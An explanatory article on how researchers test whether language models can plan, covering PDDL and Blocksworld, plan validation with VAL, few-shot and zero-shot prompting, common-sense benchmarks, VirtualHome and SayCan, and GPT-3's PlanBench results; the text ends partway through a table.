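# Testing whether language models can plan: few-shot prompts with explicit rules compared with common-sense benchmarks

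## What a planning problem is and how a prompt can pose one

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a desired one. Programs that do this, known as planners, go back at least to the early 1970s, and since 1998 their developers have compared them in the International Planning Competition. Large language models, by contrast, learn to predict how a text continues, mostly from text on the web, and the makers of the early models did not have planning in mind. From 2022 on, computer scientists at Arizona State University, and later other groups, gave language models planning problems written as text and used software to check the resulting plans. They took the problems and the checking software from planning research, and the way of posing the problems from work on language models.

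### States, actions and PDDL

The simplest kind of planning problem is the classical one, in which the initial state is fully known and every action has one certain outcome. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, write it as a triple *P* = (*D*, *I*, *G*), where *I* is the initial state, *G* is the goal, and *D* is the domain, which consists of the kinds of fact that can hold and the actions that change them. One domain can be used for any number of problems, each with its own initial state and goal.

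A state is a set of true facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. In Blocksworld, a standard domain, one hand rearranges blocks on a table. Its facts come in five forms: a block is on the table, a block is on another block, a block is clear (nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it), the hand is holding a block, and the hand is empty. With three blocks there are 16 possible facts and therefore 65,536 sets of facts, but only 22 of those sets are physically possible.

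An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and two lists of effects. The add effects become true and the delete effects become false. If all the preconditions of an action *a* hold in a state *s*, the next state is

*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, specify that an action's deletions are applied before its additions, so a fact on both lists ends up true. Facts on neither list stay the same.

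Planners read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created for the 1998 competition. A problem in PDDL has two parts, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain: a domain file with the types of fact and the actions, and a task file with the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Here is the Blocksworld action for picking a block up from the table:

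```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (ontable ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (handempty))
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (ontable ?x))))
```

The variable `?x` stands for any block. Replacing it with a particular block turns the general, or "lifted", action into a "grounded" one such as `(pick-up b)`. The effects marked `not` are the delete effects. The other three Blocksworld actions are `put-down`, `stack`, and `unstack`, which takes a block off another block.

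Suppose now that block c sits on block a, while b stands by itself. The action `(pick-up b)` is possible, because b is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. Its result is this:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| (on c a) | (on c a) |
| (ontable a) | (ontable a) |
| (clear c) | (clear c) |
| (ontable b) | |
| (clear b) | |
| (handempty) | |
| | (holding b) |

### Checking a plan

A plan is a sequence of grounded actions. It is executable if each action's preconditions hold when that action is applied, and valid if every goal fact is also true in the final state. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. When all action costs are equal, this means that no other valid plan is shorter. If the goal in the example is a on b and b on c, an optimal plan has six actions: unstack c from a, put c down, pick up b, stack b on c, pick up a, stack a on b.

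Many planning tests accept any valid plan, even a wasteful one. This relaxed task is called satisficing planning. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes a problem in which a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. OpenAI's model GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, then the red block, and then stacked the orange block on the red one. This six-action plan was valid and counted as correct. Four actions would have been enough, since the red block could have stayed where it was.

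A plan may also look sensible but fail partway through. In one of the PDDL problems from Valmeekam and colleagues, a is on b, d is on c, and the goal is c on a. GPT-4's plan was to unstack a, put it down and then pick up c. But d was still on c, so the third action was impossible and the plan failed.

A plan validator finds such faults. The one that appears most often in this literature is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) originally developed to check several thousand plans for the third planning competition. For a classical problem, VAL starts from the initial state, tests whether the first action's preconditions hold, removes its delete effects, puts in its add effects, and repeats this for each later action. It then compares the final state with the goal. In its plainest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. On request, it also names the failed action and lists the facts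 that would have to change. In GPT-4's case, it would report that c must be clear.

These checks take only one pass through the plan, however hard it was to find, and no person has to judge whether an answer seems reasonable. However, Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL accepts some faulty plans and crashes on some correct ones, and they wrote a replacement that they proved correct with a theorem prover. Blocksworld uses only the most basic part of PDDL, so such bugs probably have little effect on scores there.

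Valmeekam and colleagues used templates to turn PDDL problems into English and to turn the language model's English plan back into PDDL for VAL to check. If their software could not extract a plan from an answer, they counted the answer as wrong. A low score may therefore include some answers that failed because of their format.

### Kinds of prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terms used to describe prompts. Until then, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and put the task in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained an instruction but no solved examples, a one-shot prompt added one example, and a few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.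 On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

In planning research, a "zero-shot" prompt contains no worked example, but the term doesn't specify whether the prompt states the rules. The zero-shot prompts of Valmeekam and colleagues include a full domain description, which lists every action, when it is allowed and what it changes. Other researchers have asked for "zero-shot" plans without giving any rules. "Few-shot" is also used loosely. Valmeekam and colleagues use it for the general design of PlanBench, but for plan generation they gave the models a single example. Examples don't have to come from the domain under test either, and Corrêa and colleagues gave their models solved problems from two other domains.

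An example in the prompt may help by teaching the model the task, by only showing the expected format, or by reminding the model of something it saw in training. Brown and colleagues said their terms were neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes an old one. A planning score doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, unless the experimenter varies the prompt to test them.

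In chain-of-thought prompting, the example includes intermediate reasoning between the question and the answer, in the hope that the model will write out its own reasoning in the same way. The zero-shot form, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, just adds a sentence like "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. For planning, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote an example that gave the state before each action, the reason its preconditions held, and the state after it, much like the record a validator keeps. A model that filled in this record without mistakes would catch its own impossible actions, but nothing guarantees that its record will be correct.

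Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when the training data is a large part of the web. Brown and colleagues searched for it in GPT-3's data and judged the effect small on most of their tests, but they marked or withheld a few scores that it might have inflated. Planning researchers can avoid word-for-word copies by generating new problems. But Blocksworld has been in textbooks and papers for decades, so a model may still have read many solved problems that differ from a new one only in the names of the blocks. For this reason, some tests also rename the actions and properties, which removes the familiar words while keeping the problem's structure.

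### Knowing the actions and ordering them

Valmeekam and colleagues separate two kinds of work in everyday planning. The first is discovering which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. The second is choosing and ordering actions so that each one's preconditions are met and none undoes what another needs. Classical planners do only the second, because a person has already described the actions in a domain file.

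Training on varied text helps with discovery. Recipes, manuals and stories repeatedly mention that a door must be open before someone walks through it, or that baking a cake requires an oven. A model trained on such text can list plausible actions for a wedding or a dinner without any domain description. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, most published cases in which a language model seemed to plan were of this type. Either the standard of correctness was very loose, or the actions hardly interfered with one another, so almost any sensible order would pass.

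The right order of actions depends on the starting position, as the three blocks show. The goal is again a on b and b on c. If all three blocks stand on the table, the right first move is to pick up b. If c sits on a instead, picking up b is still allowed, and stacking it on c achieves half of the goal, but a is then under both other blocks and the hand has to take the new stack apart. Starting with the other half is no better, because once a has been cleared and put on b, b can no longer move to c. Gerald Sussman described this problem in doctoral work in the 1970s because it caused trouble for planners of the time, which handled the parts of a goal one after another. The right first move from one starting position is a mistake from the other, yet the two positions differ in only three facts (whether c is on a, whether c is on the table, whether a is clear), so descriptions of them read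 much alike.

For this reason, reading may not help with ordering. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues made the stronger claim that language models cannot carry out the search through combinations that ordering requires. But some domains have a general recipe that a model could learn from reading. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up always gives a valid plan. The plan is often longer than necessary, though for Sussman's problem it is optimal. Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often reasoned this way. A correct Blocksworld plan can therefore come from search, a known recipe or a remembered solution, and VAL accepts it in each case.

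### What "emergent" means

Much of the early interest in these tests came from claims about emergent abilities. In the planning literature, an emergent ability is one that appears in a model trained on general text without anyone having trained for it directly. Subbarao Kambhampati, of the Arizona State group, used the term in this sense in remarks that The Next Web printed, wondering what emergent capabilities, "if any", GPT-3 had for the simplest planning problems.

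Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability more narrowly as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues caution that steady progress can look like a sudden jump when an answer earns credit only if every part is right. This applies particularly to plans. A model that gets each step of a six-step plan right half the time, independently, will produce a valid plan in about 1.6% of attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, the figure is 53%. They do not think scoring explains everything, since they saw similar jumps on classification tasks, where an answer does not have several parts.

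The broader meaning of the word is harder to apply to later models. Corrêa and colleagues think that training aimed at reasoning probably caused GPT-5's large gain over earlier OpenAI models on planning problems. A model trained this way may well be able to plan, but its score is poor evidence that the ability to plan comes from training on general text alone.

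## Up to 2022: common-sense benchmarks and plans drawn from world knowledge

Before the Arizona State group published its first planning test in June 2022, claims that language models could reason or plan rested mainly on their answers to common-sense benchmarks, which are sets of questions about everyday life, and on the steps they wrote out for household tasks. The prompts generally didn't state what each action requires or changes, so the models had to supply that from their training.

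### Three common-sense benchmarks

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) used ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, to collect 12,247 multiple-choice questions. Crowd workers saw a concept, such as a river, and three related ones, such as a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. They wrote one question for each related concept, with that concept as the only right answer. One of the questions is: "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom. The right answer is the bridge, but "waterfall" is tempting because the question mentions falling water. A model needs to know that bridges cross rivers above the water and that people who stand in waterfalls get wet.

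Few of the questions involve much planning. In a sample of 100, Talmor and colleagues found that 41 drew on knowledge of where things are and only 3 on knowledge of what must be true before something else can happen. One question about the order of events is what to do before the liquid spills when tilting a drink toward one's face. The answer, to open one's mouth, is a single step.

StrategyQA (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) contains 2,780 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer and whose wording doesn't reveal those steps. To answer the question in the paper's title, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, a model has to establish when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then compare the dates. Working out which smaller questions to ask is a little like planning, but the order hardly matters because looking up one date doesn't interfere with looking up the other.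 The accuracy score also covers only the final yes or no, which a guess gets right about half the time.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a passage from four possible endings. In one item, a woman is chasing a dog that she wants to bathe, and in the right ending she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A model needs to know that a dog that dislikes baths will probably try to escape a second time. The right ending is the real continuation of the text, and a language model wrote the three wrong ones. To make the wrong endings hard to spot, Zellers and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones, replaced the generated endings that it caught, and repeated the process. Human workers then removed wrong endings that seemed realistic. About two thirds of the items come from WikiHow, a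 website of how-to articles, so much of the benchmark tests whether a model can recognize the next passage in a set of instructions.

All three benchmarks were much easier for people than for the models of their day:

| Benchmark | Options per question | People | Best model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 89% | 56% |
| StrategyQA | 2 | 87% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 95.6% | 47.3% |

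### Household plans in VirtualHome

A model can do well on all of these benchmarks without producing a plan. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang and colleagues (2022) had language models write the steps for 88 everyday tasks, such as "make breakfast". They wanted plans that a simulated person could carry out in VirtualHome, a program that models the rooms and objects of a home. They did not train their main systems on any household plans.

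VirtualHome accepts only 47,522 steps, all of a fixed form such as "open fridge". The language model wasn't given this list, so much of its output was unusable. For the task of applying lotion, a model might begin with "squeeze out a glob of lotion", which VirtualHome cannot interpret.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a second, smaller language model to map free text to permitted steps. At each point in the plan, the main model proposed several versions of the next step. The smaller model turned each proposal *â* and each permitted step *a* into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The system then chose the permitted step for which some proposal gave the highest value of

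*C*(*â*, *a*) + *β* · *P*(*â*).

Here *C* is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, *P* is the average log-probability that the main model assigned to the words of its proposal, and *β* sets the balance between them. The chosen step is a permitted one close in meaning to a proposal that the main model gave a high probability. In the lotion example, it was "pour lotion into right hand". The system replaced the original wording in the prompt with this step before asking for the next one, so that the rest of the plan would follow from a step that VirtualHome could run.

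They scored the plans on executability and correctness. Executability was the share of plans that VirtualHome could run. Every step had to be permitted and its preconditions had to hold, so a plan that took milk from a closed fridge failed. People judged correctness, since a task like "make breakfast" has no exact goal that software could check. Ten judges read each plan and marked yes or no for whether its steps could complete the task in any reasonable scenario.

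The table gives the main results for GPT-3 and for Codex, a related OpenAI model trained on program code:

| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, mapped to permitted steps | 73% | 66% |
| Codex, free text | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, mapped to permitted steps | 79% | 55% |
| People writing for VirtualHome | 100% | 70% |

Mapping made far more plans executable, but the judges rated them lower because the nearest permitted step sometimes differed in meaning from the step the model had generated. The judges rated GPT-3's free-text plans above the human ones. That comparison is a little unfair to the people, who could use only VirtualHome's limited set of actions.

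The most important number is the share of plans that were both executable and correct, and neither column gives it. For GPT-3's free text, that share can't be more than 8%, so VirtualHome could not run about nine in ten of the plans the judges approved. After mapping, the share could be anywhere from 39% to 66%. Some plans failed only because of their wording, as with the lotion, while others left out a necessary step, such as opening the fridge. The executability score counts both kinds of failure in the same way.

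### SayCan

Robots have a similar problem, since a sensible suggestion may be impossible in the robot's surroundings. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with SayCan, a system that controlled a robot in an office kitchen. The robot had already learned a set of skills, such as picking up a sponge. For each skill, Google's language model PaLM estimated how likely it was to be the right next step for the user's instruction. A separate function, trained on the robot's skills, estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, and repeated this until "done" had the highest product.

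Human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct on 101 instructions, and the robot completed 74% of the instructions in a mock kitchen. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans were correct. The gap was widest on 11 instructions where the right plan depended on how much of the task the robot had already done, with 64% of plans correct using the estimates and 18% without them. Ahn and colleagues also let PaLM write freely and mapped its text to the nearest skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done, and 74% of those plans were correct.

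### Recall or planning

In June 2022, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues objected in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* that earlier tests of planning in everyday domains had drawn on knowledge the models already had. The prompts in those tests gave no information about the domain. A model that has read thousands of breakfast recipes can write a plausible breakfast plan without working out why the steps come in that order, and the result will look just like a plan it had worked out.

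Stating the rules would let an experimenter tell whether a model is using them or remembering a plan, because stated rules can differ from the usual ones. Suppose that in one kitchen the fridge opens only when the light is off. A remembered breakfast plan would then fail, and a model could succeed only by using the rule. An experimenter can't fairly include such a rule when the prompt leaves the rules to common sense.

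Everyday tasks also have many acceptable solutions. Breakfast can be toast or cereal, and a plan for it can have four steps or fourteen, so it is hard to write one that is clearly wrong. Human judges make the test even easier because they fill in obvious steps that a plan leaves out. Someone who reads "get the milk" assumes that the fridge gets opened. The judges in the VirtualHome study only had to imagine a reasonable scenario in which the plan would work. They approved 78% of GPT-3's free-text plans, but VirtualHome could run only 8% of them.

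Multiple-choice benchmarks have definite answers, and their makers had tried to prevent simple lookup. Talmor and colleagues argued that people seldom write down facts that everyone knows, so many of the answers would not be stated explicitly on the web. Geva and colleagues rejected questions that existing models could answer too easily. But Valmeekam and colleagues thought these questions needed only shallow reasoning, and in any case a good score on them doesn't show whether a model can put actions in order.

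The objection shows only that recall could explain the scores. Valmeekam and colleagues did not rerun the older tests to find out whether it does. VirtualHome also had some rules, since it checked preconditions. But ordinary household routines already satisfy most of these preconditions, because people open a fridge before taking something out. A model that merely repeated a familiar routine would pass this check too.

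A model can plan wrongly when its recalled knowledge conflicts with the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from PaLM in its January 2023 revision, which has a text-only version of the SayCan tasks. Unusually for prompts of this kind, the prompt listed the available objects, locations and actions and warned that the robot understood no other objects or locations. When a user asked for a drink that was not a coke, PaLM planned to fetch a Sprite, which would be a good answer in most kitchens but was not on the list. The prompt still fell some way short of a full domain description because it did not state the preconditions and effects of each action.

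The best reply to the critics is that recalling suitable actions is useful and is itself part of planning. Unlike a classical planner, SayCan needed no domain file to work out that a spilled drink calls for a sponge, or that someone who has just exercised might like water and an apple. Ahn and colleagues also tested the robot without using a language model to break instructions into steps. It completed none of the 101 instructions when they fed each one directly to its control system, and 9% when they matched each one to the most similar known command.

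These systems were good at identifying the relevant actions, but their tasks gave them less chance to get the order wrong. In the solved examples that Wei and colleagues printed, the robot finds an object, picks it up, finds its destination and puts it down. Longer tasks mostly repeat this pattern with another object. On SayCan's longest tasks, PaLM's usual mistake was to stop too soon, for example after bringing only one of two objects.

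### What "zero-shot" meant

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that their prompts were longer than those of existing benchmarks because theirs stated the rules and were few-shot, while the others were zero-shot. Calling the other benchmarks zero-shot is imprecise, because whoever runs a benchmark decides how many solved examples to put before each question. Wei and colleagues, for example, used seven for CommonsenseQA and six for StrategyQA.

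Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, ran both benchmarks with no solved examples and noted that Wei and colleagues had not reported any zero-shot results. By June 2022, there were few-shot and zero-shot results for the same questions.

Huang and colleagues add to the confusion, because their "zero-shot" planners had a solved example in the prompt. It was another household task with its steps, and in the full system the software picked the example most similar to the task at hand. By the definitions that came with GPT-3, this is a one-shot prompt. "Zero-shot" in their title refers to the absence of training on the tasks. Ahn and colleagues use the word in the same way, and their prompt also contained example plans. For Zellers and colleagues, who were writing before GPT-3, it meant something else again:

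| Source | Meaning of "zero-shot" | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zellers and colleagues | Topic category missing from the training set | None; they trained models on the task |
| Huang and colleagues | No training on the tasks | One |
| Ahn and colleagues | No additional training | Several |
| Kojima and colleagues | No solved examples | None |

The loose label barely weakens the critics' main argument. A solved question about fountain pens shows a model how to lay out its answer, but gives it no information about rivers and bridges or the rules of a domain. The example in the VirtualHome prompts probably helped more, because a solved task that closely resembles the new one may contain several of the steps it needs, which the model can copy.

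Small details of a prompt can matter as much as the number of examples. Kojima and colleagues tested an OpenAI model on StrategyQA with no examples in the prompt. The model scored 12.7% with one way of asking for the final answer and 54.3% with another. Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure is probably due to answers that the scoring software could not read as yes or no.

### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

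HellaSwag no longer distinguishes between strong models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, given ten solved examples in the prompt, scored 95.3%, practically the same as humans. Much smaller models have since come close. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, and their figures imply that it answered about 92% of the items correctly.

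Many of those items are faulty. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 items in the public validation set. On a sample of items, its verdicts matched those of human annotators about as well as the annotators' verdicts matched each other. Gemini found language errors in 31% of the questions and 24% of the correct answers. In 8% of the items more than one answer was acceptable, and in 1% the answer marked as correct was not the best one. With this many doubtful items, a difference of a point or two between models that score above 90% means very little.

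A more serious problem is that some of the wrong endings are implausible in themselves. Gemini classified 85% of the items as having at least one such ending. One recommends covering a car seat in "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". A model can reject an ending like that without understanding the passage.

To find out how often this happens, Chizhov and colleagues removed the question from HellaSwag items and left only the four endings. Qwen 2.5 32B still chose the right ending about 70% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. All ten models in one comparison got the same 18% of items right this way. Zellers and colleagues had earlier done something similar with SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, it got 74.8% right, compared with 86.7% when it had the full items. They created HellaSwag partly to remove such clues from the endings, but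 evidently many remain.

On average, 68% of the models' HellaSwag answers stayed the same when the question was removed. This is not the share of HellaSwag that models can solve without the question, because it includes wrong answers, which made up most of the unchanged answers for some of the weaker models. Including the question raised Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy by about 22 percentage points, which is a real gain but a small one for a benchmark whose answers are supposed to depend entirely on the question.

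Chizhov and colleagues think that contamination, which would let a model recognize the right endings from memory, is not the main cause. Memorization wouldn't explain why so many wrong answers stayed the same, and whether an item had a close match in HellaSwag's own training set made no significant difference. They acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination for models whose training data is secret.

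The same check gave mixed results on other benchmarks. On PIQA, where a model chooses the better of two ways to do an everyday task, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 86% with the question and 77% without it. A newer, more carefully edited version of PIQA did no better, with scores of 85% and 80%. Winogrande, where the model picks one of two words to complete a sentence, did better. Gemma scored 59% with the sentence and 50% without it, the same as guessing. Winogrande's options are single words, so clumsy phrasing can't reveal the wrong one.

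## June 2022: the first test with stated rules and a solved example

*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* followed from an easier task that GPT-3 had done well. In 2021 the Arizona State group tested whether GPT-3 could extract a plan from a text by listing the actions the text describes. Subbarao Kambhampati told The Next Web that GPT-3 compared well with programs built for the purpose. But in that task the text already contains the plan. When the group asked GPT-3 to make its own plans for toy problems, the answers were very bad.

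A few hand-picked failures prove little, and the evidence that models could reason was no better. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati described most claims about reasoning in the summer of 2022 as "still somewhat anecdotal". So Valmeekam and colleagues wrote software that could generate hundreds of problems and check the answers without a human judge. The first version of their paper, dated 21 June 2022, has results for one model, the base version of GPT-3 (davinci), in one domain, Blocksworld.

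The title is blunter than the text, in which Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming language models could never reason well about actions. Kambhampati told The Next Web, "Rather than take a magisterial negative stand, we are providing a benchmark". People who believed that reasoning could emerge in language models without a special mechanism could then use the benchmark to support their view.

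### Two differences from existing benchmarks

Valmeekam and colleagues gave the models a solved example and a domain description that limited the possible actions. They claimed that both features distinguished their prompts from the tests then in use. To illustrate the contrast, they showed a full Blocksworld prompt beside nine short questions from other benchmarks. Three were mathematical word problems, two came from CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, and four were small puzzles about things like dates and shuffled objects.

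The domain description matters more than the solved example because it lets an experimenter add constraints that a memorized plan would violate. Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that everyday plans often have to meet unforeseen constraints.

The older puzzles were a little closer to planning than this contrast suggests. In one of them, Coin Flip, the model has to determine whether a coin still shows heads after some people flip it and others leave it alone. Like a planning problem, the puzzle has an initial state and actions that change it, but the question supplies the actions and the model only has to follow their effects. None of the nine questions requires the model to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

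### The Blocksworld prompt

Every prompt starts with the domain description, written in the first person by someone who is arranging blocks into stacks. It lists four actions and then ten restrictions, which amount to this:

| Action | When it is allowed | Stated result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | The hand is empty, and the block is on the table and clear | The hand holds the block |
| Unstack a block from another | The hand is empty, and the block is clear and really on the other one | The hand holds the block |
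| Put down a block | The hand holds the block | The hand is empty |
| Stack a block on another | The hand holds the block, and the other block is clear | The hand is empty |

The hand can take only one block at a time, and the prompt also explains what "clear" means.

The English prompt includes all the preconditions but not all the effects. In PDDL, picking up a block has four effects. The prompt gives only one directly, that the hand holds the block. This implies two more, that the hand is no longer empty and that the block is no longer clear. The prompt omits the fourth, that the block is no longer on the table. It also doesn't specify where a block goes when the hand puts it down, because the only restriction that mentions the table is about picking blocks up.

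English speakers fill these gaps without noticing, but even this prompt leaves some of the rules to the ordinary meaning of the words. If the actions had meaningless names, the description would have to state the missing effects.

The prompt then gives a worked example with four blocks. The blue block is on the orange one, and the red, orange and yellow blocks are on the table. One long sentence lists every fact about this arrangement, including which blocks are clear and that the hand is empty. The goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. A four-action plan follows, with one action per line, and then a tag that marks the end of the plan.

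The prompt ends with a new problem in the same layout and stops where the plan should begin. The layout is important because base GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions and just continued the text it was given. The natural continuation of this prompt is another list of actions with the same tag at the end.

In the new problem that Valmeekam and colleagues printed, red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is orange on red. GPT-4 later took six actions to solve it. GPT-3 solved it in four, which is the minimum:

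| Step | Plan in the worked example | GPT-3's plan for the new problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Unstack yellow from orange |
| 2 | Put down blue | Put down yellow |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Pick up orange |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Stack orange on red |

The two plans have the same four verbs in the same order, and orange is the covered block in both problems. GPT-3 could have produced its answer by copying the example and changing three colours. It did choose the right colours, and a validator checks only whether the plan works. Stating the rules makes it harder for a model to rely on plans remembered from training, but it doesn't stop the model from imitating the plan in the prompt. The Next Web was therefore too generous when it described the new benchmark as one that models can't cheat through pattern recognition.

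### From PDDL to English and back

Part of the software works for any domain, but someone has to write a PDDL domain file, a problem generator and a translator for each new one.

The generator chooses a random set of blocks, a random initial arrangement and a random goal, and writes them in PDDL. A classical planner solves the problem that will serve as the worked example. The translator then turns everything into English with templates, one for each kind of fact and each action. For example, `(on blue orange)` becomes "the blue block is on top of the orange block". The translator joins these phrases into the rather stiff sentences of the prompt.

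GPT-3 then continues the text, and the software keeps whatever comes before the end tag. The translator converts this text to PDDL line by line. It either matches each line to a template or takes the verb as the action and the nouns as the blocks, so small differences in wording don't necessarily make an answer wrong. The plan validator VAL then runs the plan. The planner also solves the new problem, but its solution is only for reference, and any valid plan counts as correct.

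The problems were easy for a planner. In their follow-up of February 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues described 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. Most had an optimal plan of eight actions or fewer, and Fast Downward, a widely used planner, took 0.149 seconds on average to find an optimal plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) again used 600 problems with three to five blocks.

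### The tasks and GPT-3's scores

Valmeekam and colleagues designed seven kinds of task to test several abilities related to planning. Only plan generation and optimal planning are planning problems in the full sense. The other five are meant to be simpler and to isolate one ability each. One of these, recognizing a restated goal, has three variants.

| Task | What a correct answer requires | GPT-3 correct, out of 500 |
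|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Any valid plan for a new problem | 3 (0.6%) |
| Optimal planning | A valid plan with the lowest cost | 1 (0.2%) |
| Predicting results | Saying whether a fact is true after given actions | No score reported |
| Restated goal, facts in a different order | The example's plan again | 387 (77.4%) |
| Restated goal, full to partial | The example's plan again | 346 (69.2%) |
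| Restated goal, partial to full | The example's plan again | 110 (22%) |
| Plan reuse | The first part of the example's plan | 0 (0%) |
| Replanning | A new plan after an accident | 0 (0%) |
| Generalisation | A plan made by the same procedure as the example's | 33 (6.6%) |

For the optimal planning test, the domain description adds that every action takes one minute, and the goal includes a wish to save time. The optimal plan is therefore the one with the fewest actions. GPT-3 solved one problem in this test and three in ordinary plan generation, but the difference is too small to be meaningful.

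The tasks with restated goals serve as a check on the rest of the test. Only the wording of the goal differs from the example, so a model that copies the example's plan is always right. The first variant reorders the facts in the goal, but the goal in the printed case has only one fact, so the new problem repeats the example word for word.

GPT-3 still got 113 of these 500 problems wrong, which is a lot for a copying exercise. But the software could read the other 387 answers and VAL accepted them, so GPT-3 could write plans in the required form. Since plan generation uses the same layout, format can't be the main reason GPT-3 failed there.

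The other two variants change how many facts the goal lists. A full goal lists every fact about the final arrangement, while a partial one may give only the fact that matters, such as orange on blue. GPT-3 did much worse when the example had a partial goal and the new problem a full one. In the printed case, it copied the four correct actions and reached the goal, but then continued by unstacking red from orange, putting red down, picking up yellow and stacking it on red. Red was already on the table, so the fifth action was impossible and the whole plan failed. The longer list of facts may have led GPT-3 to produce a longer plan.

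Plan reuse has the opposite difficulty, since the right answer is shorter than the example. In the printed case, the goal is to be holding the blue block while all the others are on the table. The first action of the example's plan, unstacking blue from orange, is enough to achieve this. GPT-3's plan was instead to unstack blue from red, put it down, pick up red and stack it on orange. The first action fails because blue was never on red. The plan again uses the example's verbs in the same order.

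In the replanning test, the software carries out part of a plan until the hand is holding a block. It then moves that block onto another clear block, leaving the hand empty, reports this as an accident and prompts the model for a new plan. In the printed example, the accident put the orange block on the red one, just as the plan would have done, so the goal was already met and the correct answer was an empty plan. GPT-3 instead unstacked the orange block from the red one, put it down, and then tried to stack it on the yellow block although the hand was empty.

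That question is slightly unfair to a model that continues text, because the example in the prompt shows a case where more actions were necessary. In a later revision, Valmeekam and colleagues reported a replanning score of 28 out of 500 for the same model instead of zero, though 5.6% is still very low. The model's other seven scores did not change, so the researchers had presumably changed the problems or the scoring of the replanning task.

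GPT-3's plan was too long in all three printed failures, with eight actions instead of four, four instead of one, and three instead of none. Planning includes recognizing when to stop, and nothing in particular would make a model that imitates the shape of an example stop early.

It would have been useful to also test whether models can predict the results of actions, which requires no search. The prompt gives a state and some actions, then asks whether a certain fact is now true. A model that fails at this can hardly check its own plans. Valmeekam and colleagues printed one such question, in which two actions move the yellow block from the orange block to the table, and GPT-3 is asked whether the blue block is on the orange one. GPT-3 correctly answered no, but it didn't need to follow the actions, because the blue block wasn't on the orange one at the start and neither action moved it.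 Guessing would also be right about half the time on questions like this.

### The right actions in the wrong order

The most revealing printed failure is from the generalisation task, which tests whether a model can pick up a general procedure from one example. A fixed program with loops and conditions produces the example's plan, and the same program could solve the new problem.

In the example, eight blocks stand on the table and the goal is a single tower. The goal lists the pairs of blocks out of order, beginning with blue on cyan, but the plan begins with cyan on gold because gold is at the bottom of the tower. The plan then picks up and stacks one block at a time. Comparing the goal with the plan shows that the order of the list doesn't matter and that the tower is built from the bottom up.

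The new problem has seven blocks, all on the table. The goal is to have red on blue, blue on silver, black on red, cyan on green, violet on black and silver on cyan. From the bottom up, this makes a tower of green, cyan, silver, blue, red, black and violet. A correct plan starts by putting cyan on green.

GPT-3 started with red on blue, the first pair in the list. These are its first three actions, checked against the restrictions in the prompt:

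| Action | Conditions | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up red | Hand empty, red on the table, red clear | Allowed |
| Stack red on blue | Hand holding red, blue clear | Allowed |
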